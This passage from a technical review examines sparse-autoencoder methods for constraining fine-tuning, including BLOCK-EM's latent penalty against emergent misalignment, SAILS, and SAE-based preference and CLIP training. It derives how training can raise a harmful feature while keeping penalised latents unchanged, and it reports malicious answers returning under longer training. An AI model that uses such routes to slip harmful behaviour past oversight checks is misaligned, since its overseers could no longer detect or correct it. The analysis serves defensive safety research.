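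Deleting a single inaccurate direction disturbs other features. Suppose the mismatched part of $d$ lies along a second feature $u$, perpendicular to the first feature $w$, so that $d = 0.9\,w + 0.44\,u$. Deleting $d$ leaves 81% of the second feature and subtracts $0.39x$ from it, where $x$ is the strength of the first. If the first feature is harmful intent and the second is medical vocabulary, the deletion distorts the model's signal for medical vocabulary whenever a request is harmful. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to these distorted activations, but the distortion disappears when the model runs without the deletion.

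### Penalties on chosen latents

A gentler approach adds a term to the training loss and leaves the activations alone. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used this approach in *BLOCK-EM* to prevent emergent misalignment, which the persona latents helped to explain. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice and tried to keep it from becoming malicious in unrelated conversations.

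They first fine-tuned a model without protection and compared it with the original on 44 prompts, using an SAE with about 131,000 latents at layer 20. They kept the 250 latents whose activity rose most and the 250 whose activity fell most. Steering then tested each latent in both directions: whether its decoder direction made the original model malicious, and whether the opposite push repaired the fine-tuned one. The final set had 20 latents. A second round of fine-tuning started from the original model and minimised

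$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\text{E}\left[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max\big(0,\ z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2 + \sum_{k\in K^-}\max\big(0,\ z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k\big)^2\right]$$

$z_k$ is the activity of latent $k$ in the model being trained, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activity in the original model on the same text. $K^+$ contains the latents whose activity rose in the malicious model, and $K^-$ contains those whose activity fell. The penalty applies only when a latent's activity moves the same way it did in the malicious model.

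Decoder directions affect which latents are selected, because a latent that detects the right feature but writes the wrong direction would probably fail the steering test. The penalty doesn't contain these directions, so once Ustaomeroglu and Qu had chosen the latents, training depended on the encoder.

On 29 separate test prompts, the share of malicious answers fell from 40% without the penalty to 21% at $\lambda = 10^3$ and 2.8% at $\lambda = 10^5$, where 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 gave a similar reduction, from 38% to 3%, with hardly any added incoherence. Across six other kinds of bad training data, using the same 20 latents with one setting of $\lambda$ reduced malicious answers by 93%, raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points, and lowered success at the trained task by 4%. Using 42 latents reduced malicious answers further, though the paper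 gives inconsistent figures for the reduction, from 95% to 98%.

In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's controls, penalising 20 random latents didn't reduce malicious answers at all, and penalising the 20 with the largest rises or falls in activity helped only partly. Assigning latents to $K^+$ and $K^-$ at random weakened the effect. The random latents are a weak control, because most of an SAE's latents are inactive on any given text and a penalty on them seldom applies. The second control is more convincing, because the activity of those latents did change during fine-tuning. SAILS only compares activity, but the better result with the final set shows that steering tests improve on that comparison.

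### How training gets around a penalty

We can work out which changes escape. Let $e$ be the encoder vector of a penalised latent, scaled to length 1, and let its cosine with the harmful feature $w$ be $c$. Consider the change

$$\Delta a = \frac{w - c\,e}{1-c^2}$$

Its inner product with $e$ is zero, so the latent's activity doesn't change and there is no penalty. But its component along $w$ is 1, so the harmful feature rises by the full amount.

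Avoiding the penalty this way also moves the activation by $c/\sqrt{1-c^2}$ in an unrelated direction, which is 1.0 at a cosine of 0.7, 2.1 at 0.9 and 3.9 at 0.969. A better match therefore makes the penalty harder to avoid without damaging the model, but avoiding it remains possible at any cosine below 1. Training can also use features that none of the penalised latents detect, because twenty encoder vectors constrain at most 20 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama's activations.

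With longer training, malicious answers returned even though the penalty stayed near zero throughout. After two epochs at $\lambda = 3{,}000$, they made up about 32% of answers on the test prompts.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for why the behaviour returned: the latents had changed meaning, layers after layer 20 had learned to produce the behaviour by themselves, or layer 20 contained other harmful directions that the penalty missed. Freezing the later layers didn't stop the behaviour from returning. When they replaced the model's layer-20 activation at each generated token with the original model's, the malicious answers disappeared and the model stayed coherent, so the harmful signal was already present at layer 20.

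A repeat of the search on this model found new latents that could steer it, on average about 60% as strongly as the original 20. Penalising a set of 100 latents that included both groups kept malicious answers lower during longer training. This supports the explanation that the original penalty missed some harmful directions, but we can't tell from the experiment why it missed them. The first 20 latents might have matched their features poorly, or they might have matched them well but left other harmful features unpenalised. Better decoder alignment would help select latents in the first case, but the second requires penalising more latents.

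### Penalties in preference training

Preference training teaches a model to favour answers that people rate more highly. It usually includes some limit on how far the model can move from a reference copy. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2024), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced a limit on the model's output probabilities with one on its latents. They pool each latent's activity over a whole response, then take the latents that are among the $k$ most active in either model. The penalty is the average squared difference in their activity:

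$$\frac1k\sum_{i\in I_k}\big(\bar c_i - \bar c_i^{\,\text{ref}}\big)^2$$

The penalty also misses changes that cancel out in pooling. If fine-tuning makes a latent more active on one word and less active on another by the same amount, the pooled difference is zero. Latents outside the top $k$ aren't penalized either, which matters for rare safety features that are only weakly active. As in BLOCK-EM, the penalty doesn't use the decoder.

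On Gemma-2-2B, the method won 54.7% of comparisons against the model before preference training, with answer length controlled, and 50.9% to 51.7% against four other preference-training methods. The benchmark has 805 questions, so the standard error is nearly 2 points and the smaller margins could be noise. On Gemma-2-9B, its margins over those four methods were at most 1 point. The clearer benefit was about 17% lower memory use than with the token-by-token limit on output probabilities.

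In a second experiment, which is more relevant to safety, Yin and colleagues applied the penalty only to selected groups of latents. Attacks on the model succeeded 30% of the time without the penalty, 80% with a penalty on safety-related latents and 5% with a penalty on harmful ones. A penalty on latents for French reduced French output from 80% to 3%, while German and Italian output stayed at 45% and 50%. These large, specific effects show that a set of latents can control a behaviour in training. But we can't infer from them whether the decoder directions match the model's features, because the same penalty would give the same results with a shuffled decoder.

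*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) relies more on the decoder. It uses preference training to teach a small adapter to steer a model through an SAE's latents, so every change the adapter makes is a sum of decoder directions. The most strongly steered latents describe what the model learned only to the extent that those directions are accurate. If a "politeness" latent writes a mix of politeness and agreement, training may teach the adapter to increase it because it adds agreement. Training can also combine latents so that their unwanted parts cancel, which could produce the right behaviour but a misleading list of latents.

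### Keeping changes within the dictionary

A penalty can also cover the whole activation. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) applies such a penalty to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, improves its accuracy on similar photographs but tends to reduce it on sketches and other unusual images.

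Let $\Delta r$ be the change in the model's representation of an image, $\Delta s$ the change in the SAE's code, and $W_d$ the decoder matrix. The first part of the penalty is

$$\|\Delta r - W_d\,\Delta s\|^2$$

The second part penalises latents that were inactive on the image before fine-tuning. Latents that were already active can become stronger or weaker without penalty. Morelli and colleagues describe this as reweighting the model's existing features without adding new ones.

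The first part of the penalty equals the squared change in the SAE's reconstruction error, since $W_d\,\Delta s$ is the change in its reconstruction. It therefore discourages changes to the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. The paper describes it as keeping changes inside the span of the decoder directions, but the SAE has 2,048 directions in 512 dimensions. These almost certainly span the whole space, so any change lies inside the span.

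The penalty allows changes that combine the 16 decoder directions active on an image, so decoder alignment directly affects which changes go unpenalized. Suppose the SAE has absorbed the dog feature into its labrador latent, whose direction is $(p+c)/\sqrt2$. Strengthening that latent raises the dog and labrador features equally, without penalty, but an analysis of the latents would show only that the model now gives more weight to labradors.

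A comparison with simpler penalties shows that the results hardly depend on the SAE. The L1 and L2 versions penalise any change in the representation. The PCA version penalises changes both along the 16 main axes of the original representations and outside them. The third column averages accuracy over four sets of unusual images. The last two columns show how well the original SAE fits the model after fine-tuning.

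| Method | ImageNet | Unusual images | Variance left unexplained | Active latents in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 68.3% | 59.5% | 0.22 | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 1.28 | 19% |
| L1 penalty | 82.8% | 64.3% | not given | not given |
| L2 penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 0.23 | 67% |
| PCA penalty | 82.6% | 64.5% | not given | not given |
| SAE penalty | 82.9% | 64.6% | 0.25 | 78% |

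Nearly all the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning comes from limiting change, which all four penalties do. Morelli and colleagues themselves call the gain over a direct penalty marginal. The SAE version did better on one dataset of animal photographs where the original model was weak (38.1 compared with 34.7 for L2 on images from new locations), but its score varied by 1.6 points between runs.

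Morelli and colleagues argue that the main advantage of the SAE penalty is control and interpretability. It did keep more of the same latents active than the L2 penalty, but that is part of what it trains the model to do. This shows that the model kept the same concepts only if the latents match those concepts. The penalty was also sensitive to the SAE's design. Halving or doubling the dictionary size lowered accuracy on the hardest set of unusual images from 52.6% to about 48%, though they didn't adjust the penalty's strength for each SAE.

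### When fine-tuning moves the features

All these methods train the SAE first and fine-tune the model afterwards. A decoder direction that matches a feature can become wrong because fine-tuning moves the feature. If fine-tuning rotates a feature by 14 degrees, even a perfect match drops to a cosine of 0.97, about the minimum for the published SAILS bound with 16 perpendicular features.

In one severe case, ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP raised the SAE's unexplained variance from 0.22 to 1.28, which is worse than always guessing the average representation. Only 19% of the active latents were the same as before. Interpreting the fine-tuned model with the old SAE would therefore be close to meaningless.

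Fine-tuning seems to change language models less. *Gemma Scope* (2024) compares SAEs trained on the base Gemma models with SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned versions. In a tuned model, the base SAE's reconstructions raised prediction loss only slightly more than those of an SAE trained on that model. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports a similar result for Gemma-2-2B, where the base SAE's reconstructions added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's. After two epochs of fine-tuning, BLOCK-EM's SAE still reconstructed activations well, which Ustaomeroglu and Qu take as a sign that its latents had kept their meaning.

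This evidence supports safety claims less strongly than it appears to. As earlier sections showed, good reconstruction doesn't determine the directions, so latents can change meaning without a visible change in reconstruction error. The unlearning comparison also used ordinary web text, where refusals are rare.

The base SAEs explained less of the variance in the tuned models than their small effect on the loss would suggest. *Gemma Scope* proposes that fine-tuning may mostly reweight old features but also add some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. Refusal may well depend on these new features. SAILS chooses its directions before safety training, using a base model's activations and an SAE trained on that model. If safety training creates a new refusal feature, any method that chooses directions beforehand can include it only by luck.

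### The missing control

SAILS beats ordinary LoRA by 7 to 9 points, but its starting point differs from LoRA's in more than its directions. LoRA starts with $B = 0$, while SAILS starts with 16 perpendicular columns of length 0.1. This affects training from the first step. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapter's output for an input $x$, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial A} = B^\top g\,x^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial B} = g\,(Ax)^\top$$

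When $B$ starts at zero, $A$'s first gradient is also zero, so $A$ can't change until $B$ has. With SAILS, both matrices update from the first step. Sixteen random columns of the same length would have the same advantage.

Wang and colleagues' ablations vary the layers, the rank, the SAE's width and the penalty. None of them starts $B$ from random directions, shuffled decoder directions or mean differences at the same rank and size. The ACL version of the SAILS paper does compare SAILS with PiSSA, which also starts from a nonzero $B$ and had safety rates close to LoRA's. But PiSSA's starting $B$ has a different size and takes its directions from the model's weights. So we can't attribute the gain to decoder alignment, or even to the SAE.

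The experiment that would settle this doesn't require training a new SAE. Each run would use the SAILS recipe with the same layers, rank, data and starting $A$, and always 16 perpendicular columns of length 0.1. Only the directions would differ:

| Starting directions for $B$ | What it would mean if they did as well as SAILS |
|---|---|
| Random | The gain comes from the nonzero start |
| PCA on the decoder directions of random latents | Choosing safety-related latents adds nothing |
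| Main axes of the model's activations | The SAE adds nothing to ordinary PCA |
| Mean differences for 16 categories of harm | Labelled examples can replace the SAE |
| SAILS's own directions, turned by a known angle | Errors of that size don't matter |

Shuffling the decoder gives the selected latents the directions of random ones, as in the second row, so it doesn't need a separate run. The last row is the most direct test of alignment. It replaces each column $u_i$ with $\cos\theta\,u_i + \sin\theta\,v_i$, where the $v_i$ are random perpendicular directions, which adds a known error to any existing error. If accurate directions matter, the safety rate should fall steadily as the cosine goes from 1 to 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7.

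Each run should be done twice, once with $B$ trainable and once with $B$ frozen so that only $A$ learns. Freezing $B$ prevents training from correcting a bad initialization. If the SAILS directions beat the alternatives only when $B$ is trainable, they are a good initialization but do not span a good subspace to restrict training to.

The experiment also needs repeated runs. With 500 graded responses per run and safety rates around 96%, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Five runs of each kind would reduce it to about 0.6, if the runs themselves varied little. There are eight starts, counting SAILS and three angles, so the full design has 80 runs.

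A clear win for SAILS would show that the choice of directions matters, but it wouldn't prove that its directions match the model's features, because a mixture of features can also be a useful starting point.

### How much alignment each claim needs

The cosines in this table come from the formulas above, with a 10% tolerance in each case. They apply to single directions, and a stricter tolerance would raise them.

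| Claim about a fine-tuned model | Decoder alignment it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| It has a better safety score | None in particular, since training can correct a poor start | A comparison with other starting directions, if the SAE is to get the credit |
| It changed along named directions | A cosine of at least 0.95, so that at most 10% of the direction's squared length is something else | The same match after training, when both $B$ and the features may have moved |
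| Nothing else changed | A cosine of at least 0.995, so that the unintended push is at most 10% of the intended one | Tests of other behaviours, including those for which the SAE has no latent |
| A concept is gone | A cosine of at least 0.995, so that at most 10% of the signal remains for later layers to amplify | Every direction the model uses for the concept, and a test after further training |
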